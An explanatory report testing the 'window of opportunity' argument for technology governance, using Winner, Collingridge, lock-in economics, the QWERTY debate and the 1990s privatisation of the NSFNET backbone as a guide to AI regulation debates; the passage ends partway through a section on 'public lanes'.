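# Do new technologies stay open to social change only briefly? The early internet and its use in AI governance debates

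## What does it mean to say that a technology has a window for social change?

Many writers on technology believe that people can change a new technology's design, ownership, business model or rules much more easily in the short period after it appears than they can later. This period is usually called a window of opportunity, or just a window. During it, engineers are still choosing between designs, few firms have much money at stake and legislators have written little law. Later, companies have built on one design and customers have got used to it, so anyone who wants something different must pay to undo what is already there. Hardening is the rise in the difficulty of making such changes over time.

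The commercial internet of the 1990s is the usual example. In debates over artificial intelligence, people who want early rules cite it as a chance that governments missed, while those who oppose early rules think governments were right to hold back. Both sides rely on the early-internet analogy, the claim that AI is now where the commercial internet was in the 1990s, so the lesson of that period applies. Judging the analogy requires first judging that lesson, which is less definite than it sounds because its two standard sources, both from 1980, make different claims.

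### Winner on the first choices

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the bolder version in an essay for *Modern Technology*, the 1980 collection by Baker, Brooks and colleagues. The essay is about how machines and structures settle who has power over whom, often for longer than any law does. Winner wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces an instrument, system or technique. After that, equipment, investment and habits hold the choices in place. Once a society has made its first commitments, Winner argued, its early freedom to choose "vanishes for all practical purposes." Winner compared introducing a technology to founding a state, which sets a framework for many generations.

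Winner's best-known example is some two hundred overpasses on Long Island, New York. They hang so low over the parkways, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, that a twelve-foot bus cannot pass under them. According to Robert Caro's biography of the builder Robert Moses, which was Winner's source, Moses wanted them low to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from the beach. Whether or not that was his motive, the overpasses outlasted Moses and his political allies. A later official could repeal a rule against buses with a signature, but would have to rebuild the overpasses to let buses through.

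The mechanical tomato harvester shows the effect of investment. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. Researchers also bred tougher tomatoes to survive the machine. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by one estimate the machines had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s. By then, returning to handpicking would have meant finding new growers and crews as well as writing off the equipment. Habit, the loosest of Winner's three terms, presumably covers cases like the family that chose its house because of a road.

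Some of Winner's own examples are hard to reconcile with the word "vanishes". Winner distinguished the decision whether to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its features, and thought the later ones could matter just as much. Engineers added electronic sorters to the harvester after its basic form was settled, and the addition changed the machine's effect on wealth and power in California farming. The disability movement of the 1970s is even harder to reconcile with the general claim. Its members pointed out that buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing shut many people out of public life, and these were about as settled as technologies get. Yet in 1980 Winner reported that many such artifacts were being redesigned, and the reprint of *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) puts that sentence in the past tense, describing the redesign as something that had happened.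 It seems fairest to read Winner as having shown that late change is harder than early change, not that change stops.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added a problem that Winner's passage leaves aside, known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: somebody must know about the harm, whether it has already begun or is still to come, and people must still be able to alter the technology enough to prevent it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow."

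Collingridge illustrated it with the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the remaking of social life. By the time Collingridge wrote, everyone could see the effects and hardly anyone could do much about them. Collingridge called the 1908 position the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later position the "control horn". Croy recasts the whole as a formal argument:

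- Either a technology is at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or it is at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
- If it is early, control is not possible.
- If it is late, control is not feasible.
- So control is either impossible or infeasible.

The bad timing arises because a technology's spread both reveals its harms and makes them harder to remedy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that early technologies are labile, meaning that their form is still shifting, and that their effects only become evident as firms turn them into products, deploy them, scale them up and embed them in social and economic life. Scaling up and embedding also make a technology hard to change, since other things come to depend on it.

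People who warn of a closing window often cite Collingridge's dilemma, but only half of it supports them. The dilemma holds that a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established, but also that its effects are hard to predict early on, which implies that people who act early do so without knowing what those effects will be. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions they can easily undo, which is different advice from "act now". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling found a similar but more general pattern in the academic literature on responsible innovation, which often cites the dilemma but engages little with the arguments around it.

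### Design, ownership, business model and law

Collingridge and Winner both tend to speak of "a technology" as one thing that is either open or closed. Critics charged that Collingridge's dilemma treats technology as standing outside society. He replied that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). That is fair, but it makes it more important to say which aspect has become hard to change. Winner allowed that some aspects of a single transport or communication system may stay flexible while others are completely intractable.

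Four aspects of a technology matter most for the internet and AI. Technical design is how the technology works, such as the height of a bridge or the format in which two machines exchange data. Ownership is who holds the assets and can decide about them. The business model is who pays, and for what. Law covers statutes, court rulings and the powers of regulators. Changing each one requires something different. An engineer who wants a new design has to persuade everyone whose equipment works with the old one. A government that wants a new owner has to buy, break up or outcompete the present one. A firm can drop a business model quickly if it can find another that covers its costs, but changing a law requires a legislative majority.

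These four do not necessarily harden at the same time. In American aviation, for example, the design of aircraft kept changing while the law stayed the same. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas and Political Entrepreneurs* (2012) recounts that a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled the fares and routes of US airlines from the 1930s through the 1970s. Over the same decades, the airlines went from propellers to jets.

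The example also shows that early rules can become hard to change. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, lists regulation, along with norms and market positions, among the forms that early choices about a technology may harden into. Someone who urges a government to legislate before a technology hardens is therefore proposing to harden one part of it on purpose. That may well be wise, but by the same argument, any mistakes in the legislation would also become hard to correct.

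### Policy windows

Political scientists use the word "window" in a different sense, and the two are easy to confuse. The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that a law changes only when three separate streams of activity meet. Cairney and Zahariadis describe these streams in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016). In the problem stream, policymakers' attention shifts suddenly to an issue, perhaps after an accident. In the policy stream, officials, academics and interest groups work slowly on solutions, often before anyone in power has asked for one. In the politics stream, an election or a change in the national mood gives policymakers a motive to act. A policy window is the short period in which the three streams can join, and most such windows close before anyone has used them.

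A policy window depends on the political calendar and has no fixed relation to the age of the technology. It also recurs, whereas a technology's malleable period, if Winner is right, does not. Maricopa's *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as writing that people who miss a policy window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along." Hudson's *Policy Windows* repeats Kingdon's comparison with a space launch, in which a crew that misses its slot waits for the planets to line up again.

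So a technology can be soft while no policy window is open, because nobody in government is paying attention. This may be the normal case. *Momentum*, an essay on large technical systems, observes that regulation in the West usually came after such systems had begun to grow, and that in many cases no one in government could have anticipated what private decisions would create. A policy window can also open when a system is no longer soft, as happened with the airlines. For years doctoral students found evidence in the Civil Aeronautics Board's own files that regulation was failing, but nobody listened. The economist Alfred Kahn published a major treatise on regulation in the early 1970s. By the middle of the decade the criticism had spread beyond the universities, and in 1978 Congress passed a law to end the controls on fares and routes. The policy window opened some forty years after the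 rules began, when a solution was already available, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

The airline case shows that old law can change late, but it shows very little about whether old designs can, because Congress could deregulate fares without asking anyone to rebuild an airport or an aircraft. Political scientists also don't all mean the same thing by a policy window. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis cite a review of more than 300 applications of Kingdon's framework, which found that analysts use the same terms but define them differently. Despite these differences, we can still distinguish how hard a technology is to change from how willing a legislature is to change it, which is the distinction that matters here.

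### Four claims to test

The argument that a technology has a brief window for social change contains four separate claims. The rest of the report tests them, first on the internet and then on other technologies and on AI. The case for a government to act early because the window is closing fails if any of the four is false, though the implications depend a good deal on which one.

1. Latitude falls. It costs more to change a technology's design, ownership, business model or law as the technology ages. A single late change does not refute this, since the claim concerns cost: cities did rebuild their sidewalks, and would have paid less to build them with ramps in the first place. Contrary evidence would be late changes that came about as cheaply as early ones, or early periods in which change was already hard.

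2. It falls within years, not decades. Neither Winner nor Collingridge supplied a timetable. Winner tied the loss of flexibility to "initial commitments", which is an event without a date. Collingridge compared the car of 1908 with the car of some seventy years later, and the comparison does not reveal when in between the change became hard. The urgency in present-day versions of the argument therefore comes from somewhere else, and needs evidence of its own. If hardening typically takes forty years, a government can afford to watch for ten.

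3. Latitude does not return. Here Winner and Collingridge part ways. Winner wrote of frameworks that endure for generations. Collingridge thought late control costly and slow, and often impossible, but still wanted public scrutiny of entrenched technologies to continue and, now and then, to reverse deep commitments. A new policy window does not settle the matter, because a legislature may pass a law that leaves the technology much as it was. What counts is whether people later changed the thing itself, and whether something had first made the change cheaper, such as a new rival technology.

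4. People acting inside the window could have known enough to improve the outcome. Advocates of early action rarely state this claim, and Collingridge denied it. Demos Helsinki, applying the dilemma to the internet, likewise holds that governments and the wider public could not possibly have anticipated the present problems of disinformation twenty years earlier. Croy's objection is that foresight comes by degrees. Nobody in 1908 could predict much about the petrol car, but someone judging the electric car in 1990 had eighty years of motoring to go on. Most technologies, Croy argues, lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late, and how far along they lie is an empirical question. That seems right, and it means that this claim may hold for one harm of a technology and fail for another. It is also the easiest of the four to get wrong in hindsight. A search through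 the 1990s for people who foresaw a particular harm will probably find some. The harder thing to establish is whether a legislator at the time could have told those warnings from the many that came to nothing, and whether anyone had a workable remedy to offer.

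## Why would a technology become harder to change, and how fast?

Economists, historians, sociologists and political scientists have all offered reasons why a technology might become harder to change with age. Those reasons mostly support the first of the four claims, that latitude falls. They give much less support to the second, that it falls within years, because the same mechanism can take a few months in one market and half a century in another.

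### Increasing returns

Many technologies become more attractive with each adoption, which economists call increasing returns. Makers may learn from early sales how to build a better or cheaper product. Users may also benefit directly from one another, as telephone owners do. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, calls this second source a network externality, though "network effect" is the more common term. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as a country builds more of it, because engineers use the best dam sites first.

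The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when two new technologies compete under increasing returns, chance events can commit an economy to one of them, which may not be the better one. Arthur had already presented the model behind this argument in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

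In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and half (type S) prefer B. Each buyer takes whichever is worth more at that moment and keeps it. What a technology is worth depends on the buyer's own taste and on how many people have already chosen it:

- To an R buyer, A is worth a_R + r·n_A and B is worth b_R + r·n_B, where a_R is greater than b_R.
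- To an S buyer, A is worth a_S + s·n_A and B is worth b_S + s·n_B, where b_S is greater than a_S.

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology, and r and s are the value each earlier buyer adds.

At first every R buyer takes A and every S buyer takes B, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running tally of coin tosses. If B happens to get ahead by more than (a_R − b_R)/r, its larger following outweighs the R buyers' preference for A, and they take B as well. From then on everyone takes B, and its lead only grows. Likewise, if A gets ahead by more than (b_S − a_S)/s, everyone takes A from then on. The lead is bound to cross one of these thresholds eventually, so one technology ends up with all the later buyers. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which they arrived, could not predict which technology that would be.

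By the elementary theory of random walks, the average number of buyers before lock-in is roughly the product of the leads each technology needs to win. If each buyer values their favourite at 10 more than the alternative, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value, a lead of about 10 either way decides the contest, which takes about 100 buyers on average. If each earlier buyer adds only 0.1, the decisive lead is about 100 and lock-in takes about 10,000 buyers on average, a hundred times as many.

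In the model, hardening means that the subsidy needed to change a buyer's choice grows with A's lead. In the same example, a subsidy of a little over 10 would persuade the next S buyer to choose B when A is ahead by 20, but it would have to exceed 1,000 when A is ahead by 1,010. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in, and that a subsidy large enough to work might drive out the dominant technology.

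Some of this permanence comes from the model's assumptions that nobody changes technology after buying, no third technology appears, and the benefit of another user never diminishes. Arthur relaxed the last assumption and found that two technologies can then share a market. Differences between users can also allow two technologies to coexist. Ring frames and mules, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, were both used into the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect latitude to fall, but is poor evidence that latitude never returns.

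### Calculating the speed

A simpler model, the Pólya urn, makes the speed easier to see. The economic historian Paul David used it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) to explain how one typewriter keyboard could beat its rivals.

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. An urn of red and blue balls, which stand for users of two technologies, illustrates this. The urn starts with one ball of each colour, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the chance of drawing red next rises from one in two to two in three. After thousands of draws the share of red hardly changes, but it can settle at almost any value, and the early draws largely determine which.

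Variance measures how widely the results would spread across many runs of the urn. Before the first draw, the variance of red's final share is 1/[4(n + 1)]. The variance of red's share after k draws is k/[4(n + 1)(n + k)]. Dividing the second by the first shows that the first k draws settle a fraction k/(k + n) of the final variance.

| Balls at the start (n) | Draws that settle 50% | Draws that settle 80% | Draws that settle 90% |
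|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 180 |
| 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,800 |

Whatever the starting number, the outcome is 90 per cent settled when the urn holds ten times as many balls as it did at the start. The rate of adoption determines how many years that takes, but not how much each draw hardens the outcome. If the number of users doubles every year, it grows tenfold in a little over three years. If it grows by 10 per cent a year, that takes about 24 years.

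Changing the expected outcome also takes more balls as the urn fills. Raising red's expected final share from 50 to 60 per cent requires adding red balls equal to a quarter of those already in the urn, which is 5 balls when the urn holds 20 and 500 when it holds 2,000. Starting with more balls also narrows the range of likely final shares. If the urn starts with two balls, every final share is equally likely, but if it starts with 200, red has about a 95 per cent chance of finishing between about 43 and 57 per cent.

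Anyone who uses this model to argue that a window is closing quickly therefore needs to know how large the installed base was when the contest began and how fast it is growing. The model cannot provide either figure, and the starting size may be a matter of judgment. For example, a new web browser starts with no users of its own, but everyone who used the previous one may carry their habits over to it.

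In the simple urn, both colours normally survive, so neither gains a monopoly. David relied on a stronger version, in which the advantage of being ahead grows without limit and one colour's share tends to 100 per cent. Which version fits a given technology is also an empirical question.

### Technological momentum

Arthur's model leaves out the buyers' factories and staff, which the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, thought mattered a great deal. Hughes argued that society does more to shape a technical system while the system is young, and that the system does more to shape society once it is large. He called a large system's tendency to continue in its existing direction technological momentum. This momentum comes from money already invested in factories and equipment, and from people and organisations whose skills are of little use elsewhere.

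One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical firm BASF. During the First World War it expanded its high-pressure plants for making nitrogen compounds, which explosives required. Demand for explosives collapsed after the war, leaving BASF with expensive equipment and skilled engineers with too little to do. The engineers looked for other uses for what they knew, and BASF kept using much the same technology after its original purpose had gone, first to make methanol and later to make synthetic petrol from coal.

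Sunk capital delays change even when everyone behaves sensibly. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, critics of Arthur and David, make this point in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. A firm will keep an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. If the old machine costs $8 per unit of output to run, and a new one would cost $5 per unit to run plus $4 per unit to cover its purchase price, the firm keeps the old machine, even though a firm starting without one wouldn't buy it.

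This kind of hardening is limited because machines wear out. When an old machine needs replacing, the purchase price of another like it counts again, and a newer technology may be the better choice. Change can still be delayed if parts of a system wear out at different times, because each replacement has to fit the parts that remain. Organisations can delay it too, because they outlast their equipment, and the way their departments work together has no write-off schedule as a machine does. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared the channels and codes that people in an organisation use to share information to very durable capital goods.

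Hughes thought a system with momentum could still change direction if enough of its parts came under pressure at once. This suggests that late change is more likely to follow a large shock, or several smaller ones together, than a single reform.

### Closure

Both of these explanations assume that people know what a technology is for. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that people often do not know this at first, and that settling the question helps make a design stable. Their main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. These groups wanted different things from a bicycle, and for some years makers offered very different machines.

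The air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement can end. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists had no interest in that and thought the tyre looked ridiculous. After riders with air tyres started winning races, the racers wanted the tyre too, but for speed rather than to reduce vibration. Pinch and Bijker called this kind of ending closure. They thought the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle took about two decades to stabilise, much longer than the usual story of a single invention implies.

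Unlike the other mechanisms, closure can occur without any physical obstacle to reopening the question. A group that sees the problem differently may be enough to reopen it. The disability movement that Winner described did something similar when it persuaded cities that an ordinary sidewalk was a barrier. Rebuilding the sidewalks still cost money, so agreement and sunk capital can each make the same object harder to change, at different rates.

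Winner later criticised Pinch and Bijker's approach for concentrating on the groups that have a say in a design. The approach may leave out people who are affected by a technology but never consulted by its makers. This is a serious objection for anyone interested in social change, because a design may look settled only to those who helped shape it.

### Political increasing returns

In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that increasing returns are, if anything, stronger in politics than in markets. A better product can start with a few customers and grow, but a law binds everyone in its territory, so a better law usually cannot start small and win supporters by example. Political results also depend on many people acting together, which makes it hard to organise around a new aim. It is often difficult to tell which policy caused which result, so mistakes persist. Politicians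 facing election have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that will arrive after they leave office.

Pierson's most important point here is that those who win an early contest can use their power to change the rules in their own favour, which helps them win the next one. Lawmakers may also deliberately make a rule hard to repeal because they expect their opponents to hold office one day. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a paper on scenarios for the future of AI, Jedlička (2026) cites Pierson for the view that lock-in often results less from technical merit than from coordination, sunk costs, routines and systems of governance.

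Groups that benefit from a rule do not always manage to keep it. American controls on air fares lasted about forty years and then ended within a few. Pierson's argument also suggests how early safety rules would become difficult to change. Once an agency has hired staff and firms have paid to comply, both may resist repeal. How fast this happens depends on how soon a rule creates beneficiaries and how well they organise, and has little to do with how fast users adopt the technology.

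### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous test of these ideas concerns the QWERTY keyboard layout. Economists have studied it for forty years, partly because the answer seemed so important. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, wrote that David's 1985 article had provided a paradigm case for path dependence.

David began with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent years rearranging the letters to reduce this. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and made the final changes that produced the QWERTY layout. The machine cost $125 and sold badly. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

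Rival machines soon appeared, and some had no typebars, so they did not need a layout that prevented jamming. Two successful makers used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, so the industry was settling on the layout while the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

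David's explanation was touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on Remington's layout. He identified three conditions for lock-in:

- *Technical interrelatedness.* A typewriter was worth more to an office that could find typists trained on its layout.
- *Economies of scale.* The more machines and typists used one layout, the cheaper that layout became for everyone who used it.
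- *Quasi-irreversibility of investment.* A typist who had learned one layout could not cheaply learn another.

Makers, by contrast, could change a keyboard at little cost, and that cost was falling, so they adapted the machines to the typists. The typists' skill had become hard to change, rather than the equipment.

The dispute might have been small if David had not also written that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system." The better system was supposedly the keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s. David's main evidence was a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s, according to which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

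Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They retold the case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), where they harshly criticised the Navy study. The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout and gave 18 others more training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group improved by 75 per cent and the QWERTY group by 28 per cent. However, the experimenters compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak typists, but the averages of the first four and last four scores for the QWERTY typists. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four scores alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The study did not explain how the Navy had chosen the typists. Dvorak owned the patent on the layout and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. According to a later investigator, he had run this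 one himself.

That investigator was Earle Strong, who tested the layouts again for the US government's General Services Administration in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. He concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. The experiment had only 20 typists, so it cannot rule out a small advantage for Dvorak, especially for beginners. But it makes the ten-day figure very hard to believe, as do two studies from the 1970s in which typists needed about 100 hours to roughly regain their old speed.

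Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had faced real competition. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and typists on other machines won some of them. In their account, a maker with a different keyboard in the 1880s and 1890s "had a window of opportunity, since standards were not yet established." Both sides therefore agree that it was easier to introduce a new keyboard in 1885 than in 1935, but they disagree about whether a better one lost out.

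### Three degrees of path dependence

In their later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that they thought other economists were confusing.

- *First-degree path dependence.* An early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better.
- *Second-degree path dependence.* The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
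- *Third-degree path dependence.* The choice is worse, and people either knew enough to avoid it or could now correct it at a cost below the benefit, yet they fail to do so.

They accepted that the first two are common. They considered only the third a market failure, and thought it required unusual conditions, in which someone knows that the neglected technology is better but finds no way to profit from that knowledge. Arthur's model leaves out owners. An owner could pay the first users to adopt the better technology and recover the money once it was popular, much as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new district.

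The claim that latitude for changing a technology falls over time depends only on first-degree path dependence, which almost nobody disputes. Second-degree path dependence is close to Collingridge's dilemma, since people learn that they chose badly when the choice is already hard to change. A case for acting early requires something closer to third-degree path dependence, in which someone could have known better at the time.

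Liebowitz and Margolis use video recorders as an example of an early lead that did not last. Sony launched its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling a recorder in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Going by the urn model, one reason may be that Sony's lead in users was small compared with the number of people who had yet to buy a recorder.

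But their remedy has an important gap. Owners recover early subsidies from what users later pay, so they have a reason to consider costs and benefits to users, but much less reason to consider harm to anyone else. The pollution from Collingridge's car fell largely on people who had no part in the sale. A market can therefore become locked into a product that does a great deal of damage, even if it is the one customers like best.

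### David's answer and later evidence

David eventually replied at length in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). He complained that critics had focused on whether one keyboard was efficient and had missed the general argument. He also thought that anyone who believed the market had found the best keyboard had the burden of proving it, because economic theory gives reason to expect good results from competition only under certain conditions, and network effects violate them. Arguing that a better keyboard would have won because it would have made somebody rich assumes the point in dispute.

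These points are reasonable, but they do not show that QWERTY was the wrong system, as David had claimed. He had relied on the Navy study for this, and the 1999 reply offers no better evidence for Dvorak. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defended a more modest position. He defined a path-dependent process as one that cannot shake free of its own history, and insisted that such a process may or may not be inefficient.

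The 1999 paper contains two further ideas about late change. The first is that a poor early choice has a running cost, because people keep paying to work around it. David's example was the millennium bug, which arose because programmers had stored years as two digits. Firms did manage to change the old software, but they put off the repair until the last moment, at a likely cost of some $300 billion, far more than they would have paid at the outset. Second, David, who had made QWERTY famous, conceded that the story in which a system passes a single fork and then stays locked in is a simplification for teaching. He thought most real systems meet a series of forks and are disrupted more often than the keyboard was.

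Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a history blog post, describes a 2009 laboratory experiment on lock-in by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who tested whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product over time. They found no case of this and concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. This is evidence against the idea that network effects alone can trap people. It is weaker evidence about typists, because a laboratory session cannot easily reproduce a skill that takes months to learn or an employer who will not pay for retraining.

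In the newest historical work, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Galbraith and Kay examine about 600 letters and other documents from Sholes and his partner James Densmore. They argue that QWERTY was an excellent solution to jamming. On the early machines, neighbouring typebars were likely to jam when used in succession, so Sholes assigned them to letters that seldom occur together. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, QWERTY produces only 146 such risky pairs, while Dvorak's layout would have produced 2,358. This is strong evidence that QWERTY was the better layout for the machines of the 1870s.

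Galbraith and Kay go further and deny that the survival of QWERTY is true path dependence. They point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, yet hardly anyone does. This argument is less persuasive, because typists would still have to retrain. The software removes only the cost of changing the machine, which David had already described as low in the 1890s. Their findings about Sholes also fit David's account better than they suggest. Sholes was trying to prevent jams in a machine that few people alive today have used, and by "historical accident" David meant a choice made for reasons unconnected with the consequences that interest us later, not a random choice.

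The letters show that Sholes and Densmore were still discussing changes to the keyboard in 1877, four years after Remington began production. David dates lock-in to the mid-1890s, roughly twenty years after the first sales. For much of that time the layout became little harder to change, because there were few machines and hardly any trained typists. Most of the hardening seems to have come in the last ten years or so, when sales were booming and typing schools were teaching thousands of people to use one layout. Anyone who measured the window for change from the date of the invention would have expected it to close much too early.

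## How were the ownership and law of the internet settled in the 1990s?

In 1990 the main long-distance network of the American internet was partly publicly funded, and businesses could use it only to support research. By the end of 1998 private companies ran the long-distance networks, and Congress had passed laws on online liability and copyright that remain in force. Officials and legislators made these decisions one at a time. Someone proposed an alternative to nearly every decision, though some alternatives had far more support than others.

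### The research-only rule

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, set up a network called NSFNET in the mid-1980s to connect supercomputer centres. It soon became the internet's backbone, the high-capacity lines that link smaller networks. Universities connected to regional networks, which connected to NSFNET. From 1987, Merit, a Michigan university consortium, ran NSFNET for the NSF in partnership with IBM and the telephone company MCI.

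Under a draft acceptable use policy of 1988, traffic on the NSFNET backbone had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities." Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, give the example of the legal database Lexis, which could serve law students over the network but not Apple's legal department. Some commercial traffic was allowed from the start. In 1988 Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, persuaded officials to let MCI's commercial email service connect as an experiment, because researchers could then write to more people.

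The NSF reworded its acceptable use policy in June 1990, so that traffic had to support "research and education in and among academic institutions." Although the change looks slight, Curran (2015) recalled in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* that it was enough for service providers to stop asking new customers why they wanted to connect. The NSF's website dates the opening to March 1991, but purely commercial networks still had trouble sending traffic across the backbone after that. In October 1992 Congress passed an amendment by Representative Rick Boucher that allowed other uses if they tended to make the network more useful for research and education, a test almost any paying customer could meet.

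The alternative was to keep the rule and let businesses build a separate internet. Three companies showed that this was practical in 1991, when they set up their own exchange to pass traffic to one another without using NSFNET. But Stephen Wolff, who ran networking at the NSF, feared that the internet would split in two, according to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), a narrative history. Hardly anyone defended the rule. At a House hearing in March 1992, witnesses from both research networks and companies complained that it hindered them.

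### The handover to private carriers

Federal officials had intended to hand the backbone to industry since at least 1989. Under a government plan from May of that year, quoted in Kahin's *Commercialization of the Internet* (1990), industry would "supplant the government in supplying these network services." A bill Senator Al Gore introduced in 1989 would have phased out the public network once commercial networks could meet researchers' needs. Kesan and Shah found no dissent on this point among witnesses who testified about the bill. One telecommunications executive suggested that a nonprofit corporation of government and industry direct the network, but only for five years.

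The backbone was also only partly public. Kahin reported that private companies already owned the physical circuits, and that the NSF paid less than $3 million of the backbone's annual cost of roughly $10 million. The State of Michigan gave $1 million, and IBM and MCI covered the rest with contributed services. The NSF did, however, control who could connect and on what terms.

The most developed alternative came from a workshop at Harvard in March 1990, which Kahin's report summarises. The NSF let regional networks use the backbone for free, which gave private carriers little reason to build their own. Under the alternative, the NSF would have given the money to users, who would then have bought service from the carrier of their choice. But grants to researchers would have favoured scientists who already had federal funding, and payments to universities would have amounted to an entitlement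 programme, which was rare for the NSF. Providing one free backbone was also simpler than dealing with 500 universities, and the workshop ended without a plan.

The backbone's operators then sped up the handover. In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a nonprofit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to run NSFNET. The NSF agreed in a letter that ANS could also sell connections to commercial users over the same lines, but did not make this public for about a year. Rival companies were furious, and the loudest dispute of the handover was about which companies would benefit from it. Schrader (1992), the head of one of the rivals, told the House hearing that the privatisation had been "inappropriate", and compared it to giving a federal park to K-mart. But the rivals wanted equal terms for private carriers, and so did Mitchell Kapor of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties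 group, who also chaired the rivals' exchange.

After this the NSF acted more openly. It published a draft design in June 1992, received more than 240 pages of comments from industry groups, and issued the final version in May 1993. Under the final design, several private backbones would replace NSFNET and exchange traffic at a few access points. The regional networks would buy service from private carriers, with NSF support that declined to zero over four years. A temporary version of the Harvard idea therefore survived.

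Gore himself had changed his position by then. In 1991 he wanted the federal government to fund a new national network for its first five years. On 21 December 1992, shortly before becoming vice president, he said that the private sector would build and pay for it. Kesan and Shah note that telephone companies gave the Democratic Party $90,000 on the same day. The timing is striking, but it is weak evidence that the money influenced him, because his 1989 bill already provided for an eventual handover to the private sector.

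According to Harris and Gerich's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (1996), the regional networks were supposed to switch from NSFNET to new carriers by 31 October 1994, but every one of them missed the date. One was a day late and others took three or four months longer. One or two moved, ran into trouble on their new carrier's lines and went back to NSFNET for a while. In January 1995 Merit began sending irrevocable 60-day termination notices for one connection point after another. NSFNET closed on 30 April 1995.

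The NSF did not set the terms on which the private backbones in its new design had to accept traffic from one another. Kesan and Shah think this was a serious mistake, because network effects allow a large carrier to gain by refusing to connect with a small one. They counted five major backbone companies in 1995 and five in 2000, after several mergers and much growth. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* likewise traces the later lack of interconnection rules to the NSF's handover.

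### The "public lane"

The closest thing to organised opposition came after the NSF had settled its design. By January 1994 America's Public Television Stations, a lobbying group, was asking for free carriage of nonprofit programming on up to 20 per cent of the coming "information superhighway" (Behrens, 1994, *Lobbying for 'public lanes' on highway*). The group thought this modest, since the government had once set aside 30 per cent of television channels for noncommercial use (Current, *APTS presents highway bill, subcommittees want revisions*). By March the main bills in both houses of Congress offered nonprofits reduced rates instead of free carriage.

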